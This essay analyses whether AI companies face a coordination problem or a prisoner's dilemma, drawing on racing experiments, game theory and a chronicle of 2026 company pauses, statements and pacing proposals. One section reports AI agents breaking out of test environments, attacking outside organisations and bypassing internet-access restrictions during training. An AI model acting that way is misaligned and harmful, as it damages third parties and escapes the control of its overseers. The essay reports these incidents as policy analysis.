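Players in the 60% and 90% versions would have a coordination problem if these two plans were their only options. But they could change their choice every round, and a small lead won the whole prize. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would win with only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% version. That is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, by contrast, a small advance brings only a small gain.

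After the first round, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% version and 56% of the time in the 60% and 90% versions. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices.

Players made fewer unsafe choices at the higher risks, but risk may not be the reason. The researchers added the 10% version later, and 69% of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. When the analysis adjusts for nationality and other differences between players, the effect of risk is too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

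People seemed to respond more to each other. When a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data. In their preregistered analysis, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

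The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead clearly reduced Unsafe choices only after both players had chosen Safe, and only in one version of the analysis. If anything, players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again when they were ahead.

This experiment doesn't test a shared disaster, because the setback falls only on the winner. A reckless opponent could take the prize but couldn't ruin a careful player, so players couldn't protect each other by choosing Safe. The experiment is better evidence of how people copy a competitor than of whether they would stop together.

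### The same race played by language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play this race against copies of themselves, and compared the results with the human data. They collected 60 records of play from each model. These are some of the average rates of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
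|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but people varied much more than most of the models. A computer analysis sorted the records into eleven common patterns, and people produced all eleven. Claude Opus 5 followed only two, and both began with a round in which each player chose Safe. GPT-5-nano followed three cautious patterns 95% of the time.

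The models also differed in what influenced their choices most. The opponent's last move best predicted what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. GPT-5-nano responded most to the gap between the two companies, while two of the Gemini models responded most to the level of risk. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind. But when the researchers told it that a risk-taker ran its company, it chose Unsafe more often when it was ahead.

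A model can choose sensibly by accident, so Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time. But it correctly worked out the new state of the race after a round only 22% of the time, and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The seven models in the comparison may understand the game better. Most of them are also small versions, so these results don't show how the strongest models would play. But a researcher who used language models in place of people would get different forecasts from different models.

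### From the laboratory to firms

Firms have much more to lose than anybody in these experiments. In a typical two-hour session of the effort game, a student could earn between $5.74 and $35.30. Higher stakes might make a company's leaders think harder, but the company would also lose more by trusting the wrong rival. The experiments by Battalio and colleagues give some reason to expect that higher stakes would discourage cooperation when a firm has to be very sure that its rival will cooperate too.

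Firms also meet the same rivals repeatedly, like the fixed pairs that nearly always reached the highest effort. In the eight stag hunt experiments, there was also some sign that people chose stag more often when they could expect to meet the same partner again. This probably supports pacing more than permanent stopping, because a firm can slow down, see what its rival does and speed up again, but it can stop for good only once. Students who chose badly could also try again in the next round, but a disaster would leave nobody to learn from it.

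Repetition helps less when one prize outweighs everything before it. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated a population of players who copied successful strategies. Players who started safe and then matched their opponent limited unsafe development when the final prize was far away. When it was close, a player could win it by being unsafe from the start, and matching came too late. In their example, where unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast, everybody is better off being safe once the risk of disaster from unsafe development is above 33%, but in the close race safety spreads only when that risk is above 78%.

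Firms could communicate, which all of the stag hunts in the table ruled out. But a promise to stop isn't necessarily convincing. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in some stag hunts, a player who means to hunt hare still gains if the other hunts stag. A racing firm at d = 0.4 likewise earns more if its rival stops, so it would promise to stop whether or not it meant to. Experiments on whether such promises help have given mixed results. In Barrett and Dannenberg's climate game, players could make pledges before contributing, but the groups that were unsure of the threshold still failed.

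The number of firms may matter most. Later experiments on the effort game also found that groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of six. Two dominant firms would resemble the successful pairs, but the experiments would give much less reason to expect coordination if there were a few more rivals that could each keep the race going.

### An experiment on stopping

A direct test of whether a firm stops when its rival does would need a danger that only racing creates and that ruins both players. Fudenberg and Koh's model could be turned into a computer game in which ten seconds stand for a year. Each player would earn a continuous income that grows at a rate of 0.5 a year while that player races and shrinks at 0.25 a year while the rival races. Either player could press a button to stop for good. A disaster would end both incomes, and the danger would last until both players had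 stopped. The game would also have a small, constant chance of ending without a disaster, equivalent to a discount rate of 0.1, so that players would value earlier income more.

If players learn instantly when their rival stops, the theory predicts that they will keep racing at a hazard rate of 0.45 and stop at once at a rate of 1. But a rate of 1 would be only a weak test of the effect of seeing whether the rival has stopped, because at that rate a player should stop even without this news if the rival is at least 5% likely to stop.

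A hazard rate of 0.51, just inside the coordination problem, would separate the explanations better. If the players had to choose at the start between stopping and racing for ever, and got no news of each other, each would need to be about 64% sure that the other would stop to choose stopping. With instant news, according to the theory, both should stop however doubtful they were at first, provided each knows that the other is rational. If players stopped much more often with news than without it, that would support the theory. However, a player whose rival had stopped would gain only about 10% by stopping too instead of racing on, so people would need practice to notice the difference.

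Researchers could use the same game to measure how much trust people need before they stop first. Each player would face computer opponents and be told what share of them would stop after learning that the player had stopped. The rest would never stop. At a hazard rate of 1 and with news taking 20 seconds on average, a player should stop first if at least 17% of the opponents would follow. If most people stopped first only when the share was 50% or more, real firms would probably need much stronger evidence about their rivals than the theory suggests.

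## What AI companies have said and done about stopping together

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said they would slow down, or would like to, if their rivals did the same. If they meant it, the race between them is a coordination problem, since a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if its rivals had stopped. But a firm has a reason to say this in either game, so its actions are better evidence of which game it is in than its statements are.

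### Why a promise to stop proves little

A firm that has decided to race gains if its rival stops, whether the game is a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. It would therefore promise to stop if that helped persuade the rival to stop too.

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that an agreement to cooperate can fail to reassure the players who make it. In his example, a stag hunt, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the defector gets 8. Cooperating is the better choice only for a player who is at least 87.5% sure the other will cooperate. Agreeing beforehand to cooperate gives a doubtful player no reason to become surer, because a player who planned to defect would also agree, hoping to get 8 instead of 7.

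Suppose 95% of firms in a coordination problem would promise to stop if their rivals stopped, and 90% of firms in a prisoner's dilemma would promise the same. Someone who first thought the two games equally likely would, after hearing the promise, put the chance of a coordination problem at 51%.

A firm in a prisoner's dilemma can be sincere when it calls for an enforceable slowdown. Both firms would be better off stopping together, so each would sign an agreement that a court or an inspector could enforce, but neither would stop without one. Asking for such an agreement is therefore evidence only that the firm prefers both stopping to both racing.

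### Small doubts and friendly words

Firms can also fail to stop together even when nearly all of them want to. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström model two states deciding whether to buy new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. Nearly every state would most prefer that neither arm, but there is a small chance that arming costs a state so little that it will arm whatever the other does.

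For example, suppose a state and its rival each get 0 if neither arms. Arming costs a state between 0 and 10, with every level equally likely. A state gains 0.5 from being armed against an unarmed rival and loses 12 from being unarmed against an armed one. The 5% of states with a cost below 0.5 always arm. But a state that faces a 5% chance of an armed rival will arm if its cost is below about 1.1, which raises the chance to 11%. Knowing this, states with costs up to about 1.7 arm too, and so on until every state arms. They pay an average of 5 each, although 95% of them would have preferred that nobody armed.

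Baliga and Sjöström then let the states talk before they choose. Since every state wants the other to stay unarmed, Aumann's argument suggests that talking would be useless. They prove that it can nevertheless make an arms race unlikely, provided that states certain to arm are rare enough. The example has an equilibrium in which each state first sends either a friendly or a hostile message:

| Cost of arming | Share of states | Message | Choice after two friendly messages |
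|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.1 | 21% | Friendly | Arms |
| 2.1 to 3.6 | 15% | Hostile | Does not arise |
| Above 3.6 | 64% | Friendly | Does not arm |

Both states arm if one message is friendly and the other hostile but, oddly, neither arms if both messages are hostile. Overall, both states arm 30% of the time, one arms alone 27% of the time, and neither arms 43% of the time. Without talking, both always arm. If the gain from being armed alone were 0.05 instead of 0.5, so that only 0.5% of states were certain to arm, both would arm about 8% of the time after talking.

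About a quarter of the friendly messages are lies. For a state in the middle group, arming costs little enough that it prefers a certain arms race to holding back and risking being deceived. But arming costs too much for it to gain from deceiving a friendly rival, so it openly says that it is hostile. This removes the group whose fear would otherwise have spread to everyone else.

AI companies don't behave this way, but the pattern suggests how to interpret their statements. The companies most willing to slow down and those least willing both have reason to sound cooperative. A company would benefit from hiding that it won't slow down, so admitting this is more informative than promising to slow down.

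### From Davos to the employees' statement

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every other company and country would pause. He answered, "I think so," and added that the coordination would be hard. In *Special Report*, the podcaster Liron Shapira replays the exchange and calls coordination the only obstacle Hassabis saw.

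The question assumed that rivals would pause, so an honest yes from a firm would point to a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a firm does best by racing while everyone else pauses. But advocating a pause isn't quite the same as stopping one's own laboratory. Hassabis has also since stepped down as chief executive, according to The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, and his answer in an interview doesn't bind his successor. Shapira also worries that Google DeepMind is sending mixed signals, because its frontier policy lead responded to a post supporting a coordinated slowdown with a meme that Shapira took as mockery.

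Dario Amodei of Anthropic, appearing with Hassabis in another session at Davos, blamed the pace of AI development on foreign rivals. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two could work it out.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge applied regardless of what anyone else did, as if stopping were the dominant choice at high risk. In either game, a firm that expects its rival to continue does best to continue too, so the new policy can't show which game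 Anthropic thinks it is playing.

The following month, campaigners planned a protest outside AI companies' offices. They wanted each company to commit to stopping AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to stop. *Open Thread 424* on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, explains that the protesters left out Google DeepMind because Hassabis had informally agreed to something similar. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new policy did not make the commitment.

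A company risks little by promising to stop only if all its rivals do, because a single refusal anywhere in the world releases it. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer described an earlier Anthropic pledge as one that "never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse. In June, after headlines that Anthropic had called for a pause, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* that the company only wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to use. He called this "cost-free" rhetoric, timed for its stock market listing.

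In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff of Google DeepMind. According to the statement, competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down by itself. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

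That is true of firms in both games when they expect their rivals to race. But the statement may help in a coordination problem by creating common knowledge. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, meaning that everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A firm that privately wants to stop has little reason to act on that wish if it thinks its rival doesn't share it. When the chief scientists of several rivals sign the same statement, each of them at least learns that the others are worried, though in a prisoner's dilemma this wouldn't change any firm's decision.

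### The pauses between July and September

That same month, OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

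OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

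Both companies probably gave up a good deal by taking these measures. But they gave the behaviour of their own systems as the reason, and neither made its pause depend on what its rivals did. A company whose agents attack other people's computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and government inquiries that its competitors don't. It avoids those losses by stopping, whether or not anybody else stops. The pauses are therefore good evidence that companies will give up some progress to avoid a private loss, but much weaker evidence that they would do so to avoid a disaster that would ruin everyone.

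Both companies that paused in August had discovered similar failures in their own systems, so each had a reason to slow down regardless of what the other did. The overlap between their pauses therefore doesn't show that one company followed the other.

*Same Song, New Ticker* cites an October post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. A firm that holds back a finished model earns nothing from it during the delay but may still develop at full speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of permanent stopping, the danger comes from development, so such a delay would not reduce the risk.

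### The September essay and the replies to it

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes the first step of his plan, which Anthropic would take alone. It would give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, and let them watch its safety practices from inside. Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that by early December, OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators.

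This is the clearest case in the 2026 record of one company moving first and a rival following. But each company gave up little, and neither had to slow development. The arrangement could matter most later, if the evaluators tell a firm whether its rival has really stopped. To do that, they would have to report to someone outside the company they are monitoring. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that until the companies settle and publish the details, the arrangement remains voluntary and under their control.

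As a next step, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Agreements with authoritarian states would follow. He ranked these from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; joint testing before release; a speed limit on recursive self-improvement; and a full pause. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and might make everyone much safer.

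That argument concerns the payoff to a firm that holds back alone. The less a firm would lose by doing so, the less sure it has to be that its rival will hold back too. But reducing that loss can't turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, because in a prisoner's dilemma a firm would race even if its rival had stopped, and that choice depends on other payoffs.

Altman wrote that pacing didn't mean stopping, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." He thought companies could start on safety without waiting for new laws. Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei, but Mark Zuckerberg did not. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

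Zuckerberg's reply may be more informative than the agreement of the other three, because Meta would benefit if its rivals slowed down and so had little reason to discourage them. He may think that the risk is low, or that each company can manage its own risk. Either belief could keep Meta racing after the others had stopped, and the danger would continue even if only one company kept racing.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of falling behind China. The article also compares the AI race with two earlier cases. In 1975, scientists working on new DNA technologies met at Asilomar and did much to keep research from advancing faster than safety measures. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and many people died as a result. The article concludes that scientific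 rivals can sometimes restrain themselves but commercial rivals seldom do. Two cases are too few to establish that, but Boeing did hide a danger that later did the company enormous harm.

### A delay of six weeks

On November 30, Amodei published a second part of his essay. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had caused the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

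Anthropic also promised that when a new model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models, with an exception for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier company.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) reports estimates by forecasters at the AI Futures Project of how long these measures would delay AI progress. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day waiting period would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest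 of the company's research would continue. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too low, and all of the estimates are very uncertain.

Anthropic's rivals would want to know which figure to believe. A company that gave up six weeks in a close race would be taking a real risk to show that it was serious. Giving up three days would be weaker evidence, because even a company that meant to keep racing could do the same.

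They would also have to take Anthropic's word for it. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training begins. But it also reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on October 26, disclosed a delay of more than a month. Because a company can get into legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus, the filing is better evidence than the essay, and the blog accepts that something was delayed.

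There was no public sign by early December that a rival had delayed its own training in reply. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. But companies work on such models for months before releasing them, so these releases can't show how Google or OpenAI responded to something they learned in October or November.

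Amodei has a different explanation of how good practices spread. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually become more interested in the practices. If he is right, a safety practice can help a firm attract staff, which gives the firm a reason to adopt it whatever its rivals do. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, and that its rivals copy that too. Stopping development also seems unlikely to help a company recruit people to build its models.

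In the second part of his essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states mustn't build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise doesn't depend on what a rival does, whereas the February policy lets the company continue if it has no clear lead. The two may be consistent if the policy applies when safeguards are inadequate and the promise applies when Anthropic believes safe AI is impossible, but a rival couldn't easily predict what Anthropic would do at a risk of 40%.

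The AI Futures Project wants to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Under its plan, the United States would resume if China seemed determined to race, but only as fast as it had to. Amodei wouldn't test China's intentions by stopping first.

### Whether to pause alone

Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) started a long argument that autumn. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the position that companies, their employees and countries should stop building superintelligence even if they expect others to continue. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes this definition and sets out the two kinds of plan Alexander compares.

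Plan A is a global pause, which Alexander thinks is the best option but unlikely. If that fails, Plan C is for the companies that take alignment most seriously to stay as far ahead as possible, pause together at the critical point, and use the time to make their AI safe. They would release it just before less careful companies caught up. Alexander fears that if the careful companies stop now and their most worried employees leave, nobody will be left to carry out Plan C.

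Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, from March, defends pausing against people who misunderstand the proposal. It is a mock dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing that the United States and China both stop training new models, and the opponent keeps asking what happens if only America stops.

Plan C assumes that the less careful companies will race whatever anybody else does, and that the careful ones face a coordination problem they can solve when the danger is greatest. It also assumes that the danger depends on who wins, much as a country does in Tan's model when it thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If that is right, a careful company that stops alone makes a disaster more likely, instead of leaving the risk unchanged as in the one-shot table.

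In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The promise doesn't apply when every company thinks it is the only careful one.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that Plan C amounts to the same thing as a crude call for America to win. In both, one side believes it is good and accelerates to act before the bad side does. If every company reasons this way, they all race. Scott Alexander answered that he had never given up on bargaining. In a reply quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he ranks a pause by everyone first and a pause among the careful companies second. So their disagreement is mostly about what a company should do if nobody else will agree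 to pause.

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that much of the hope lies in doing well without a global pause, but he rejects the idea that it is acceptable to help build something dangerous because others would build it anyway. He also thinks that employees who resign with a warning can make an agreement more likely, so limited stopping and raising awareness may help even Plan C.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied to Alexander on November 3 in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. He argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a pause, in which a company stops for good and dismisses its staff. In Irving's version, a company stops frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller-scale capabilities research too, and moves the staff who did that work to alignment and products. If other companies don't pause in response, it resumes training. The company can define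 the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with its rivals.

A company that can resume after stopping needs less confidence that its rivals will follow. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if a careful company carries on, 30% if it stops for good while the others race, and zero if they all stop. Stopping for good lowers the risk only if the others are more than 33% likely to follow. Now suppose the company can resume after a few months if nobody follows, and that losing some of its lead raises the risk in that case to 21%. A pause then lowers the risk if the others are more than about 5% likely to follow. A pause of Irving's kind would therefore be worth trying even if Alexander is nearly right about the rivals.

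Irving also argues that promising to pause if rivals do is no easier for a company than pausing on its own. To keep such a promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, which companies don't usually do. He has a point, but his own plan has some of the same problem. A company that has paused must still judge whether its rivals are following before it resumes, and its investors will probably be quick to decide that they aren't.

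Irving's pause assumes that at least one important rival would respond to a stop it could see. That could happen in a coordination problem, where the rival wants to stop once the company has, or in a prisoner's dilemma if the rival expects the race to resume unless it stops too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. If the rival is certain to race anyway, Irving's company loses a few months, while a company that followed SURA exactly would drop out of the race.

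### Competition law

A joint slowdown could also be illegal. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and The Tribune asks whether it might prevent AI companies from jointly restricting production. Amodei wants the government to give the companies a waiver. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in the Los Angeles Times that a few powerful companies shouldn't write the rules for everybody else under the protection of a waiver.

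If one company slows down and a rival sees this and independently does the same, they have not made an agreement. If the race is a coordination problem and each company can see what the others do, they may not need one. They would still have to be careful about what they say. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to invite his only rival to end a price war. A public offer to slow down if others do might raise a similar antitrust question. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the companies need an enforceable agreement, and antitrust law is a much greater obstacle.

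### What conduct would tell the two games apart

The best evidence would come from a company that stopped at real cost, in a way its rivals could see, when they had no separate reason to stop. The rivals' response would then depend on the game, and on how easily the company could start again:

| The company's stop | Rival's best response in a prisoner's dilemma | Rival's best response in a coordination problem |
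|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | May stop, to keep the race from resuming | Stops |
| Hard to reverse | Races on | Stops |

A short pause is therefore a poor test if a rival joins it, because the rival may have joined only for fear that the race would otherwise resume. A stop that would take a year or two to undo would be a much better test. For instance, a company could rent out its training chips on long contracts and let its customers confirm that they had them. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome the chance to get ahead. But a company might reasonably refuse to take that risk just to run a test, so a stop like this is less likely than a short pause.

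Even a good test wouldn't settle whether the companies face a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. A rival might keep racing because it doubts the news, expects a third company to carry on, or thinks the danger is smaller. It might also stop for its own reasons. Suppose that rivals would match a costly stop 60% of the time in a coordination problem and 10% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma. A match would then raise the chance of a coordination problem from 50% to 86%, and no match would lower it from 50% to 31%. With the earlier numbers, a promise changed that chance by only one percentage point.

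Watching the company that stopped first would also help. If it starts training again as soon as its rival has stopped, it is acting as a firm does in a prisoner's dilemma, and its pause was probably a way of getting ahead. If it stays stopped when it could safely overtake, it has turned down the gain from training while its rival is stopped, which is the gain that defines a prisoner's dilemma.

OpenAI's pause in September was the closest thing to such a test in 2026, since it was costly and public and covered the company's most capable models. But OpenAI had said it would resume once it was confident in its safeguards. A rival that wanted to stop only for as long as OpenAI did would have had to guess how long that would be, and had no reason to think its own decision would make any difference.
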